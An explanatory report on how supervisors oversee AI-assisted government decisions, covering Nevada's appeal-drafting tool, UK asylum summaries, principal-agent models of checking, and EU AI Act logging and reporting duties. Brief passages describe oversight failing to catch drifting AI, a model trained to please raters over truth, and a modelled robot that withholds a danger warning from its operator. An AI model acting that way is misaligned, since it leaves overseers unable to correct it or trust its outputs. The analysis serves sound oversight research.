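# Human oversight of AI-assisted government decisions when supervisors lack information

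## What supervisors need to know about an AI-assisted official decision

Human oversight of AI-assisted government decisions means monitoring what an AI system contributes to official decisions and stepping in when the system goes wrong. These are administrative decisions, which a public body makes about a particular person or organisation, such as whether to grant a benefit, permit or visa. A decision is AI-assisted when an AI system makes it, recommends an outcome, ranks the cases, summarises the evidence or drafts the ruling. A reviewer is the official who checks a single case, before or after the decision takes effect. A supervisor is a person or body with legal power over the agency's decisions as a whole: the head of the agency, an ombudsman (who investigates complaints against public bodies), an auditor, a regulator, a court or a legislature.

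Supervisors get most of their information from the agency they supervise, and the agency usually knows more about its own conduct than they do. This information asymmetry is much older than AI. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (2025), which draws lessons from administrative law, points out that agencies are expert bodies in specialised fields and that other branches of government have always struggled to oversee them.

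### One refusal, from application to court

Nevada's employment agency is introducing a Google-run AI tool for appeals against its decisions on unemployment benefit, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*. Officials say that a human will verify the tool's work. Suppose that a worker quits her job because her new shift ends after the last bus home. State law withholds benefit from people who leave work without good cause, so the agency refuses her claim. She appeals, and at the hearing she mentions the bus once. (The worker is invented. The tool is real.)

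Some information is missing before any software runs. A hearing transcript records only what people said, so it leaves out the timetable someone didn't think to bring and the answer to a question nobody asked.

The transcript then goes into the tool. Gizmodo describes the design as retrieval-augmented generation, in which the software searches a database of Nevada unemployment law and earlier appeals, and a language model writes a draft ruling based on the results. The draft does not show the earlier cases that the search did not return or any testimony that the model left out, and it reads just as smoothly if the testimony about the bus is missing.

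The draft then goes to the reviewer, an appeals referee, who can also open the transcript. A referee who also held the hearing may remember the bus, which is a real protection. She signs the ruling, perhaps after changing it, and the signed version goes into the file. The first draft, her changes and any record of how long she spent on the transcript are lost unless somebody set up the software to save them.

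The agency head sees even less. Fortune (2024) reported that Nevada turned to the tool to clear a backlog, so the natural figures to report to the head are the number of appeals closed and the days waited, both of which would improve if referees stopped opening transcripts altogether.

A court will review this case only if the worker brings it, and she can hardly complain that software lost her evidence if nobody told her about the software. The Nevada Independent's *Wrong answers, faster*, an opinion piece hostile to the project, warns that claimants may not know about the tool and cannot opt out of it. State lawmakers have also raised concerns about transparency. According to the news report, the rollout was late because accuracy rates were lower than the agency wanted, which means that somebody had those rates. A legislator would want to see them, the method behind them, and the level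 at which the agency decided the tool was good enough.

It is not known how much of this loss actually happens in Nevada, but asylum decisions in the United Kingdom are better documented. The Home Office, the interior ministry, uses a language model to summarise asylum interview transcripts for the officials who decide the claims. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) points out that claimants may correct the interview record but never see the summary, although they are best placed to notice an omission. The department checked 203 of the summaries and failed 45 of them, about 22%. It has not published the marking form, so outsiders cannot tell whether a failure means a misspelled town or a missing account of torture. According to *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, by Open Rights Group, a campaign group that obtained internal documents, departmental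 experts checked 0.3% of summaries between April and July 2026.

Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026) relays the Home Office's reply to WIRED that trained caseworkers make the decisions and that the tools "do not make decisions on claims". That may well be true, but the concern is what caseworkers read before deciding, because a summary that leaves out information can mislead even a conscientious official.

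### One case and the whole pattern

A supervisor may lack information about one case, such as whether this worker's ruling left out the bus, or about the pattern, such as how often the tool leaves out evidence like this and whose evidence it is. Knowing one does not reveal the other. A referee who catches the missing bus has fixed one ruling but does not know whether the same thing happens in one draft out of ten or one out of a thousand. A minister who knows that 22% of checked summaries failed does not know which asylum seekers to call back. The remedies also differ, since a wrong ruling calls for a new ruling, while a bad pattern may call for suspending the tool.

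*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) builds this difference into its plan for oversight. Real-time oversight corrects or halts single outputs. Systemic oversight looks at aggregates over days or weeks and leads to retraining or redesign, and compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties. The paper's example of something to monitor across many decisions is fairness between groups. A system's error profile (how its errors divide between wrongful refusals and wrongful grants, and among groups of people) also has to be monitored this way, because no single case file contains it.

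Outsiders can sometimes find the pattern without inside access. *Accountable Artificial Intelligence* (Busuioc, 2020) describes COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. Its maker kept the method secret, but journalists at ProPublica found a racial disparity by comparing the scores with what defendants went on to do. The company disputed the finding by appealing to a different standard of fairness, so people still disagreed about what counts as an error after the numbers were known. Benefit refusals are harder to study in this way. A defendant's later arrest is on record, but nothing that happens after a refusal shows whether the claimant was entitled to the money, so someone has to decide the case again to find out.

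Often nobody has the information a supervisor needs, although the phrase "information asymmetry" suggests that somebody has it and is withholding it. If experts checked 0.3% of the Home Office summaries, there may be no verdict to disclose for the other 99.7%. Disclosure rules help when the agency knows something the supervisor doesn't, but when neither knows, somebody has to do the checking first.

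### Power without knowledge

Legal texts tend to describe oversight in terms of powers, such as the power to overturn or to suspend. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that power is one condition out of four. They take the main aim of oversight to be reducing risk, and hold that a person is effective at it if and only if that person has:

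- causal power, meaning the ability to make a real difference to the system or its effects (a stop button that isn't connected does not count);
- epistemic access, meaning sufficient knowledge of the situation, including what the risk is and which action would reduce it;
- self-control, meaning the ability to choose any of the available actions and carry it through, which exhaustion or sheer tedium can destroy;
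- fitting intentions, meaning that the person actually wants to do the job that the role requires.

A supervisor can have the power to intervene without the information needed to use it. Nevada's agency head could presumably suspend the drafting tool at any time, but has no reason to do so without knowing about the missing evidence. The agency head then keeps formal authority, the legal right to decide, but real authority, actual control over the outcome, tends to shift to whoever has the information.

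A recent exchange in the British parliament shows that legislators can lack this information too. In October 2026 a member asked the Department for Work and Pensions how many benefit claims AI models had referred for investigation in each year since 2023, what proportion investigators had upheld, and how the rates differed between protected groups. Supervisors need such figures to look for a pattern across decisions. In its reply, recorded in full in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), the department said it does not use AI "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". It gave none of the rates, but listed its other work against fraud and error, including an expansion of Targeted Case Reviews, which check Universal Credit claims at risk of being incorrect. Four weeks later IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that the department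 was testing an AI model to identify claims for review, with staff making all the decisions. The two statements are compatible, because a review is not a fraud investigation and the reply ruled out only direct referrals. But the member, who had asked about AI and benefit claims, did not learn of the test from the reply.

Australia has the reverse problem, because its aged-care assessors can recognise a bad result but cannot change it. They interview older people who need care and enter the answers into an Integrated Assessment Tool, which sets a funding level. ANAO, the national audit office, describes the tool as a rules-based algorithm, so it is simpler than a language model, but it poses much the same difficulty for oversight. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports that the Ombudsman found in October 2026 that assessors who judge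 a result clinically inappropriate have no legal authority to override the tool by replacing that result.

The other two conditions matter especially for reviewers. Sterz and colleagues warn of role conflicts, in which the person who uses the tool to get work done is also supposed to guard against its faults. They add that an official who must file a report after every override may let some doubtful outputs stand. They also think automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, is especially likely when a system usually works well. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) argues that a person who must click "approve" on every case, but does so without real judgment, is not an overseer even though the process requires their approval.

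It would be a mistake to treat the four conditions as a finding. They are a conceptual analysis, and the word "sufficient" carries a lot of weight in them. The paper defends this vagueness on the ground that different settings need different amounts of knowledge. It does have one uncomfortable consequence for agencies that rely on a signature. In this account the first three conditions are also the conditions for moral responsibility, so an official who signed without any way of knowing about an error is not responsible for it. (An official who had the transcript one click away and never opened it is another matter.)

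### What there is to find out

For a supervisor of AI-assisted decisions, sufficient knowledge comes down to five things.

A supervisor needs to know that an agency used AI, which is not always disclosed. Illingworth reports that neither Home Office asylum tool appears on the government's public register of algorithms, and Open Rights Group found that claimants are not told about the tools either.

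Supervisors also need to know what evidence the system received. In the Nevada case, this means the transcript, the passages of law and the earlier appeals that the search returned. A court cannot reconstruct this evidence from the ruling alone.

It is harder for supervisors to establish what the system left out, because they have to compare the output with everything that went in. *What are human assessors good for*, in The Medical Republic, reports that Senator David Pocock asked at an Australian Senate hearing on the aged-care tool what assessors are for if they cannot override the algorithm and it ignores their qualitative input. An assessor's note about a frightened widow, for example, may be in the file without affecting the result.

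To tell whether a result was wrong, supervisors also need an answer from outside the system to compare it with. The Australian Ombudsman found the administration of the tool unreasonable but did not test whether its results were clinically correct or how often people got a wrong one. The finding is legitimate as a judgment about process, but the error rate remains unknown.

Finally, someone must have the power to stop an AI-assisted decision, and the supervisor must know who that is. England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise grades in 2020. Its external advisory group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm, according to the European Data Protection Supervisor's briefing *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025).

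Supervisors need more than access to these facts. Gaube and colleagues observe that people who monitor a system need the relevant signs to be available, and must also notice them and interpret them correctly. For example, a figure on page 90 of an annual report is available to supervisors, but they probably won't notice it.

### What AI changes

Human officials also lose evidence, misread statutes and sign things they haven't read. So why should AI make the supervisor's position any worse?

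One reason is that a single error can repeat across every case. Twenty referees who misunderstand the law will misunderstand it in different ways, and their disagreements give an attentive supervisor something to notice. Nevada's own case for its tool, which NASCIO (2025), an association of state technology chiefs, has published, is that it applies the law more consistently "across all cases". If the tool is right, that is a genuine gain for claimants. If it misreads the rule on good cause, everyone who quit over a bus gets the same wrong draft, and the rulings look admirably uniform. The Ofqual algorithm lowered about 40% of students' grades below what their teachers had predicted, all in one summer. (Teachers can be generous, so this is not a 40% error rate, but it gives an idea of the reach of one design choice.)

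Vendors are another reason. A human official's employer can at least ask the official to explain a decision. Busuioc describes vendors that use trade secrecy to keep a system's workings even from the public body that bought it. The agency then relies on the vendor to report faults that would lose it money and damage its reputation. The supervisor therefore faces two information gaps, one between the vendor and the agency and another between the agency and the supervisor.

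The system also changes over time, and a new version of the model may behave differently from the one that was tested. The Australian department defended the aged-care tool by citing 22,000 live trials of its questions in 2023, but the Ombudsman replied that the trials involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. Even an unchanged model can get worse as new cases stop resembling the ones it learned from, which engineers call model drift.

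Fluent drafts are easier to approve than to check. Fordham IPLJ (2024), a law journal, reports that AI was expected to cut the time per ruling in Nevada from three hours to five minutes. An hour of testimony is roughly 9,000 words, which takes more than half an hour to read. If the five minutes are meant to include the referee's check, the referee is not rereading the transcript. Fortune reported in 2024 a concern that people would give cases only a perfunctory glance. The agency says the time saved frees referees for legal analysis. It might, depending on how referees use the time, but supervisors can't learn that from the number of appeals closed.

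Software can be easier to review than a caseworker, because it can record its inputs and outputs exactly, while nobody can replay a person's train of thought. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* suggests that techniques for inspecting a model's reasoning could one day give better assurance than human agencies provide. But somebody has to keep the records, and Busuioc noted in 2020 that many algorithms used in high-stakes public decisions had no audit trail.

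Agencies and lawmakers have four main instruments for giving supervisors the information they lack. The first is a log, which the software writes as it runs, of what it received, did and produced. The second is reporting, in which the agency turns logs and the results of checks into figures and sends them to its supervisor. The third is public disclosure, which tells everyone else that a tool exists, what it is for and how well it performs. This includes claimants, who know what their own evidence was. The fourth is a trigger, a rule stating which event or measurement starts a review, who carries it out and what the agency suspends in the meantime. For example, a trigger could require Nevada's referees to go back to writing their own rulings if ten drafts in one month had missing testimony, until someone had found the cause.

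## Theory: why a supervisor with full powers may stop checking

Nevada's agency head can suspend the drafting tool but has little way of knowing when to do so. Economists call this a principal-agent problem. A principal hands work to an agent who will know more about it than she does, and must decide how closely to check it. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, put the distinction between formal and real authority into mathematical form. They had company boards and managers in mind, but their model also fits an official who signs off on AI-assisted decisions. It implies that she may all but stop checking even if nobody is lazy, biased or dishonest.

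### The model

A principal and an agent face several possible projects and can carry out one of them or none. For an agency head, a project is one way of deciding a case. The model runs as follows:

1. The agent learns what each project is worth with probability e. If he learns nothing, he proposes nothing.
2. The principal does some digging of her own and becomes informed with probability E. A higher E costs her more effort, written g(E).
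3. If she is informed, she picks the project she likes best, which is worth B to her, whatever the agent proposed.
4. If she is uninformed and the agent has a proposal, she approves it. He proposes what suits him, and with probability α it suits her too. (In the simplest version, a proposal that doesn't suit her is worth nothing to her.)

Her expected payoff is therefore

EB + (1 − E)eαB − g(E)

and her gain from learning a little more is (1 − αe)B. She would have got αeB anyway by signing whatever the agent sent up, so her own digging earns her only the remainder. She raises E until the extra effort costs as much as the extra gain. Anything that makes the agent better informed, or brings his proposals closer to what she wants, gives her less reason to look.

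Aghion and Tirole assume that some projects are so bad that a supervisor shouldn't choose one blindly, but that the agent's proposal never leaves her worse off than doing nothing. She therefore "rubber-stamps", in their phrase, a proposal she hasn't examined, and the agent then has real authority.

That assumption is generous for government decisions, since a wrongful refusal can make someone lose their home. Suppose a wrong proposal does L times as much harm as a right one does good. Approving proposals unseen still does more good than harm on average as long as α is greater than (1 − α)L. With α at 0.9, that holds until L reaches 9. But the result depends on whose harm L includes. If the claimant bears the loss and the agency head hardly feels it, she will keep approving proposals unseen well past the point where the public would want her to stop.

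### A worked example

Let B = 1, α = 0.9 and the cost of effort be E²/2, so that her best choice of E is 1 − αe. Before the agency buys an AI tool, its staff come up with a proposal half the time (e = 0.5), and she chooses E = 0.55. The tool raises e to 0.95, and she cuts E to 0.145.

She is right to do so, because her net payoff rises from 0.60 to 0.87. Most of the gain comes from a drop in the share of cases in which neither she nor the agent has an answer, from about 22% to 4%, which an agency with a backlog would consider a success.

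Then α falls to 0.5, perhaps because the law has changed or the vendor has released a new version of the model. She doesn't notice and leaves E unchanged.

| Situation | e | α | E | Net payoff | Unsuitable proposals approved, as a share of all cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tool | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 2% |
| With the tool | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.145 | 0.87 | 8% |
| α falls, she doesn't notice | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.145 | 0.54 | 41% |
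| α falls, she knows and adjusts | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.525 | 0.61 | 23% |

Most of the drop from 0.87 comes from the worse proposals themselves, and she would have suffered it even with perfect knowledge. Her ignorance costs her a further 0.07. That is a modest amount, but it is enough to leave her worse off than before she had the tool, whereas a supervisor who noticed would still come out slightly ahead. (These are illustrative numbers. They show how the mechanism works, not how large the effect is in any real agency.)

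Checking less was therefore a reasonable response to a better agent. A rule that forced E back up to 0.55 while α was still 0.9 would have made her work harder for little benefit. The harm comes from the later change, which she is less able to notice because she checks less.

### Would she really fail to notice?

In the example as it stands, the supervisor would probably notice the decline. With E at 0.145, she is informed about 145 cases in every thousand. Among those where the agent had a proposal, the share of unsuitable proposals would rise from a tenth to a half, and anyone keeping count would see this within weeks. The decline could stay hidden only if some other condition also held.

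She may have far more work to supervise than the example assumes. Aghion and Tirole extend the model to a principal who divides her attention among several subordinates. Under the example's assumptions, supervising ten identical streams of work would cut E for each from 14.5% to about 1.5%. The Home Office's rate of checking asylum summaries was lower still, at 0.3%.

The decline may also affect only one small group. Suppose 2% of appeals come from people who quit their jobs because of transport problems. A thousand appeals would then include twenty from this group, and she would be informed about three of them. If the tool started getting all of the group's appeals wrong, its average accuracy would barely change.

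Supervisors may also check drafts without anyone counting the corrections. Twenty referees could each correct a few drafts a month and each think the errors were bad luck. Aghion and Tirole suggest roughly measuring who has real authority by counting how often principals overrule agents, though they warn that agents may hold back proposals they expect principals to reject.

Time pressure makes this worse. In another extension of the model, the principal can investigate only by delaying a project whose value eventually expires. The shorter the project's useful life, the sooner she stops investigating and approves it, and if α is high enough, she approves it without investigating. Agencies that buy AI tools to clear a backlog face this kind of pressure from the start.

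### The reviewer's version of the problem

An agency head rarely reads case files herself. She relies on reviewers, who face a similar calculation with every draft.

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) gives an example in which finding an error that is present takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes ten, and missing it takes up 600 minutes of somebody's time later. A reviewer who knows how often the tool errs and wants to minimize the total time should check for about 12 minutes if 10% of drafts contain an error and about 4 minutes if 2% do. Below roughly 0.85%, she shouldn't check at all. Errors slip through at the same rate of 0.85% in the 10% and 2% cases, so the whole benefit of the better tool is faster work.

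If she thinks the tool errs a tenth as often as it really does, and the real rate is high enough that she still does some checking, she appears to save about 12 minutes per draft. Once the later effects of the missed errors are counted, she has lost 33.5 minutes. A reviewer who overestimates the rate tenfold loses only about 7 minutes, so when nobody has measured the error rate lately, it is much better to overestimate it than to underestimate it.

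Lijo tested this on an AI reviewer that had to check the nine figures in each brief against company filings. When the instructions understated the error rate tenfold, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures and passed a wrong one in 22.5% of briefs instead of none. This fits the prediction that misplaced trust makes work faster and worse. But the reviewer's checking was all or nothing, whereas the formula predicts a gradual decline. One AI model's behaviour is also weak evidence about human referees.

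Lijo's reviewer counts the 600 minutes as if they were her own. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) drops that assumption. In its model, a worker weighs her own rewards, penalties and effort when deciding whether to hand a task to an AI system and how hard to verify the result. The institution has more at stake in the outcome than she does and gives her effort less weight.

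In the paper's illustrative example, the worker gets a task right 75% of the time and the AI system 65%. One worker is poor at spotting errors, and doing the task by hand takes her 4 units of effort. If she hands everything to the AI and checks nothing, her payoff rises from 0.5 to 3.1, while the institution's falls from 6.3 to 4.9. A colleague who is much better at spotting errors benefits from checking the AI's output. Her success rate reaches about 79%, and the institution's payoff rises to about 8.1.

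Neither worker is biased or mistaken about the tool. Each does best by delegating either everything or nothing, so a small difference in skill or improvement in the tool can make a worker switch abruptly from one to the other. An agency head who sees only signed rulings can't tell which of the two workers signed them.

### An AI system has no interests of its own

Principal-agent theory was originally about people who shirk or put their careers first. Software does neither, so the theory may seem not to apply to it.

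But α need not reflect a motive. For an administrative decision, it can stand for the share of proposals that match what the law requires, and that share can be low because somebody specified the task badly or because the training data contain few similar cases. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2025) describes such a mismatch as "technically induced rather than motivational". *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) keeps the theory's vocabulary of delegation but replaces diverging interests with misalignment and behavioural drift, meaning a system's inherited or developed dispositions that depart from what the principal laid down. This seems a good enough answer, at least for the result about checking, because the principal's payoff depends on how often a proposal suits her, not on why it doesn't.

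Software does differ from Aghion and Tirole's agent in two ways. Their agent admits it when he has learned nothing, whereas a language model usually returns a fluent draft either way. In the model's terms, e is close to 1 almost by construction, and the tool's ignorance shows up as a lower α, which is harder to see than an empty page. Their agent also works less hard if he expects the principal to overrule him, which gives her a reason to hold back. A drafting tool can't lose heart, so that argument for leaving the agent alone fails for the tool. (It may still hold for the referees.)

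The agency may not control α either. *Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026) uses the term "stacked delegation" for an organisation that delegates judgement to an AI system while an outside vendor limits what the system will recommend. The organisation can adjust its prompts and workflow but cannot widen those limits, and it may not know where they are. In Park's experiments with business scenarios, a model that had gone through alignment training (tuning towards values the vendor has chosen, such as safety and honesty) was much less likely to change its recommendation when the context gave a legitimate reason to. A vendor update could therefore lower α overnight even if the agency changed none of its own settings.

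### When an agency volunteers information

The agency that uses the software does have an interest in getting its way. Aghion and Tirole ask when an agent would volunteer information that makes it easier for the principal to investigate. If the principal becomes informed, she chooses what suits her, which also suits the agent with probability β. If she stays uninformed, the agent gets what he wants whenever he has a proposal, which happens with probability e. So he volunteers the information only if β is greater than e.

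Suppose β is 0.8 for an agency and its ombudsman. When e is 0.5, the agency gains from a well-informed ombudsman, who can resolve cases that its own staff could not. Once an AI tool raises e to 0.95, the agency rarely needs that help, and a better-informed ombudsman mainly interferes more. The agency then stops volunteering information, even if it has no scandal to hide. This version of the model leaves out the legal duties and reputational concerns of real agencies, but it suggests that voluntary disclosure could stop as AI tools become more capable.

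A supervisor who knows nothing still has some leverage. In a footnote, Aghion and Tirole consider the case where one of the possible projects would do real harm to the principal and the agent can prove which one it is. The principal can then refuse to approve anything until he gives her evidence that rules the harmful project out. Nevada's agency head could do the same by rejecting any draft that doesn't list the testimony it relied on. But the threat works only if the evidence exists in a form she can verify.

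### Control over what the supervisor reads

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a principal who becomes informed knows the value of every project. But real supervisors get their information from files and summaries that other people or systems selected. Niu (2026) argues in *The Chancellor Trap* that the person at the top keeps the right to decide, while control passes to whatever selects the documents, drafts the texts and sets the performance measures.

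Niu's examples come from imperial China. Under the Tang dynasty, emperors used palace eunuchs to bypass a slow civil service on urgent military business, and the eunuchs came to decide which reports the emperor saw first. They could influence his decisions without falsifying anything, because if a report of famine reached him after he had approved a campaign, it played no part in that decision. Under the Ming, secretaries attached a slip with a proposed reply to each document. Only the emperor could approve the reply, which he did with a stroke of red ink, but to reject it he had to work the matter out from scratch.

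A tool like Nevada's performs both jobs, since it retrieves the earlier cases and then writes the ruling. Performance measures matter in a different way. Developers often train language models on human ratings, and a model trained like this learns to produce what raters approve of, which may or may not be what is true. An agency that judges its tool by the number of appeals closed makes much the same mistake. (Among other remedies, Niu proposes a right to audit what the retrieval step left out.)

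The history makes the mechanism plausible but doesn't show how common it is. Niu therefore tests one implication, that governments that handle more of their business through digital services will have fewer AI failures on public record. The data cover ten advanced democracies from 2016 to 2024. Niu takes incidents from the AI Incident Database, which draws on press reports and other public sources, and measures digital services with a United Nations index that runs from 0 to 1. Niu compares each country with its own past and relates each year's incidents to the previous year's index, which leaves 80 observations.

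A rise of 0.1 in the index is associated with a fall of about ten percentage points in the chance that a country has any recorded incident in a given year (coefficient −1.004, standard error 0.498). The index has no clear association with the number of incidents per million people (−0.018, standard error 0.124). Niu considers these results consistent with administrations reporting fewer incidents without necessarily becoming safer.

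The estimate is fragile. With ten countries, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −2.1 to +0.1, which includes zero. The UN publishes its index only every second year, so half of the yearly values can't be new measurements. Niu also runs a version limited to countries that had incidents in some years and none in others. That estimate has the same sign and is significant at the 5% level, but it is based on 48 observations from six countries.

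A larger sample would narrow the interval but not settle the question, because the database records only failures that somebody has publicised. The count falls whether digital services help an agency fix mistakes early or hide them. The rate of incidents per head has the same problem, since it counts the same cases. Niu concedes that the data cannot rule out that these states really are safer, and points to welfare scandals in Australia and the Netherlands, where harm built up over long quiet periods. But those cases are famous because they went wrong, so they can't show how many quiet administrations were quiet because things were going well. A supervisor that relies on complaints can't tell whether an agency makes few mistakes or its mistakes stay hidden. Finding out would take active inspection, in which the supervisor chooses the cases.

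### Could the AI system raise the alarm?

If the supervisor can't rely on either the agency or the public record to alert her, perhaps the system could request a review itself. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) models this possibility. Only the human knows how much she minds each possible outcome, and only the AI system has information about whether its proposal is dangerous. The system can go ahead or request a review, in which case she can trust the proposal or step in. They share a goal, so neither has any reason to deceive the other.

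In Tong's example, a warehouse robot proposes a fast retrieval from a high shelf. The operator gains 430 points if the shelf is sound and loses 840 if it is damaged. She can't see the shelf and puts the chance of damage at 0.30, so her expected gain is 0.70 × 430 − 0.30 × 840, or 49 points. She would step in only if she thought the chance of damage was above about 0.34.

The robot's sensors show that the shelf is damaged. But asking the supervisor loses the robot 100 points, and if she dismisses the request as routine, she will approve the move anyway. So the robot doesn't ask, and the load falls, although she could have stopped the move and both of them would have wanted her to.

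Tong's main result is that a credible request removes this avoidable harm. If both sides understand that the robot asks only when it has detected danger, the operator learns from a request that the shelf is damaged, and she stops the move. Her earlier estimate of the risk no longer affects whether asking is worthwhile. This arrangement gains an average of 96 points over never asking, across sound and damaged shelves and allowing for the robot's uncertainty about how much she minds an accident.

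For a benefits agency, the equivalent would be a drafting tool that sends a ruling back with a warning when it has found no law that fits the testimony. Such warnings would have to be rare, because if the tool flagged every draft, the referee couldn't tell which ones needed checking. They also depend on the system detecting that something is wrong. This is a problem for Nevada, where a model that left out the testimony about the bus may not detect that anything is missing.

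Tong also considers what happens if the human keeps ignoring requests and learns only from results. The human eventually learns to intervene, but how long this takes depends on how much each result reveals. The warehouse operator needs only one accident, because in Tong's example a load never falls from a sound shelf. A wrongful benefit refusal looks much like a correct one to the agency, so each result provides very little evidence. If each case supplied a thousandth of a unit of evidence (on Tong's logarithmic scale), a human starting from the same 0.30 would begin to intervene only after about 178 harmful decisions on average.

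### Public trust and the feeling of control

Voters are principals too, one step further removed than officials, and they might press for more checking if they sensed that officials had lost control. Wuttke and colleagues use principal-agent theory to predict how the public will respond to AI in government. They argue that people may be unable to understand how the system decides, to challenge its decisions, or to do without it once the staff who used to do the work have gone. They expect "failure by success", in which early gains in efficiency win support and hide these problems until AI use is widespread.

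Wuttke and colleagues tested this in a UK survey experiment, with hypotheses registered in advance and 1,198 people in the final analysis. Each participant read three short scenarios about tax, welfare benefits and bail. In each scenario, either officials did the work by hand or AI did it with clear benefits. Some of the AI versions also included a paragraph about one of the three problems.

Reading only about the benefits raised average trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71. It also raised the sense of having lost control from 4.14 to 4.50 on a seven-point scale, which the researchers had not predicted. When a scenario mentioned one of the problems, trust fell below its level in the scenario without AI, and the sense of having lost control rose to about 5.4. In the groups that read about a problem, between 66% and 71% of people wanted the state to use less AI.

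The experiment measured how people felt after reading a hypothetical scenario and did not change anyone's actual control. The researchers also told participants about the problems, which tends not to happen in practice. Still, the rise in trust suggests that a government that publicises only the benefits may face little public pressure to check more.

Suppose the agency in the worked example has come to depend on the tool and let its experienced staff go, so that digging is twice as hard for the supervisor. Even if she learns that α has fallen to 0.5, her best choice of E is now about 0.26 instead of 0.525. Her payoff is then 0.54, no better than if she had kept her staff and never learned that α had fallen.

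## Law: powers to intervene and rights to be informed

In Aghion and Tirole's model, the agent shares what he knows only when it suits him. A legislature can remove that choice by requiring an agency to keep records, report faults and open its files. Legal texts show who must do these things and from what date, but not whether anyone complies.

Whether a supervisor receives information automatically or has to request it affects which problems she can find. An ombudsman who gets an error rate every quarter can spot a problem she didn't suspect. If she only has a right to see documents, she must first know that the system exists and suspect a problem with it.

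### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets its heaviest duties for "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists the stand-alone uses that count as high-risk, including tools that public authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits or examine asylum and visa applications. The provider is whoever develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer is the body that uses it. If a European benefits agency bought Nevada's tool, Google would normally be the provider and the agency the deployer. In each EU country, regulators called market surveillance authorities enforce the Act.

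Most of the high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but technical standards and national authorities weren't ready, so the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. The duties will apply to systems already in use by then only if their design changes significantly, except that public authorities and their suppliers must comply by 2 August 2030 even if it doesn't. A tool launched in 2028 probably has to comply from the start. Cooley, a law firm, lists 2030 as the deadline for every high-risk system intended for public authorities, but the sentence that sets this deadline is in a paragraph about systems already in use. An agency that adopts a drafting tool in November 2027 and doesn't change its design could use it for more than two and a half years before these duties apply.

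Once they do apply, these rules give reviewers fairly good support. Article 14, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires a design that lets reviewers understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, stay alert to automation bias, override an output and stop the system. Under Article 13, the provider must supply instructions that give the expected accuracy and, "when appropriate", the performance for particular groups of people. The agency must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. As written, these requirements come close to the conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for effective oversight. But the accuracy figure comes from the provider's own testing. If the tool does badly on this agency's appeals about bus timetables,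 reviewers won't learn this from the instructions.

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the system runs. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* shows that the Act sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a public place. Those logs must include the time of each use and the people who verified a match. The Act doesn't specify what a benefits tool must log. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual system logs miss failures in how people delegate to the tool and oversee it.

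The provider and the agency must each keep the logs they control for a period "appropriate to the intended purpose", and for at least six months. National law can require longer. If the agency refuses a claim in January, rejects the appeal in June and faces an ombudsman's inquiry in September, the log of the January decision may already have been deleted. The ombudsman could then argue that six months was not appropriate for a decision that people can challenge for longer.

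### What European regulators and claimants receive

A market surveillance authority receives some information without asking for it. Before a public body first uses most kinds of Annex III system, it must assess the likely effect on fundamental rights and send the authority the results. If the body later has reason to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the provider and the authority and suspend use. It must also immediately report serious incidents, which include deaths, serious harm to health or property, and breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. Discrimination against disabled claimants by a drafting tool would probably count as a serious incident, but it is much less clear that dropping testimony about a bus would.

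The authority has seven days after a report to take appropriate measures, and the provider may not alter the system in a way that could hide the cause before telling the authorities. But both rules depend on someone noticing the problem, and an agency that checks 0.3% of its summaries, as the Home Office did, will seldom have reason to think anything is wrong.

The authority can request much more, including technical documents, logs and training data. It can demand source code only if it needs the code to assess compliance and other methods have proved insufficient.

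When one company makes both the tool and the general-purpose model underneath it, the EU's AI Office usually supervises the company, while a national authority supervises the agency using the tool. In these cases, the company reports serious incidents to the AI Office, which must pass the information to the authority in the country where the company or its representative is based. If a Portuguese agency uses a tool whose maker has its representative in Ireland, the maker's report goes to the AI Office and then to the Irish authority, so the Portuguese authority depends mainly on the agency's own report.

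Before using an Annex III system, public authorities must also register that use in an EU database, and they may not use a system that its provider has failed to register. Anyone can consult most of the database, but only the Commission and the authorities that supervise law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control can see the entries for those fields. An ombudsman outside that group could not use the database to discover a tool that summarises asylum interviews.

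A provider may also conclude that its tool isn't high-risk even though it falls within Annex III, for example because it only prepares material for somebody else's assessment. The maker of a summarising tool could well argue this. The Commission wanted to stop registering such tools, and Cooley reports that the legislators refused. But they did simplify the registration entry, deleting, among other things, the provider's short summary of why it thinks the tool isn't high-risk. The provider must still document its reasoning, but an authority now has to request it.

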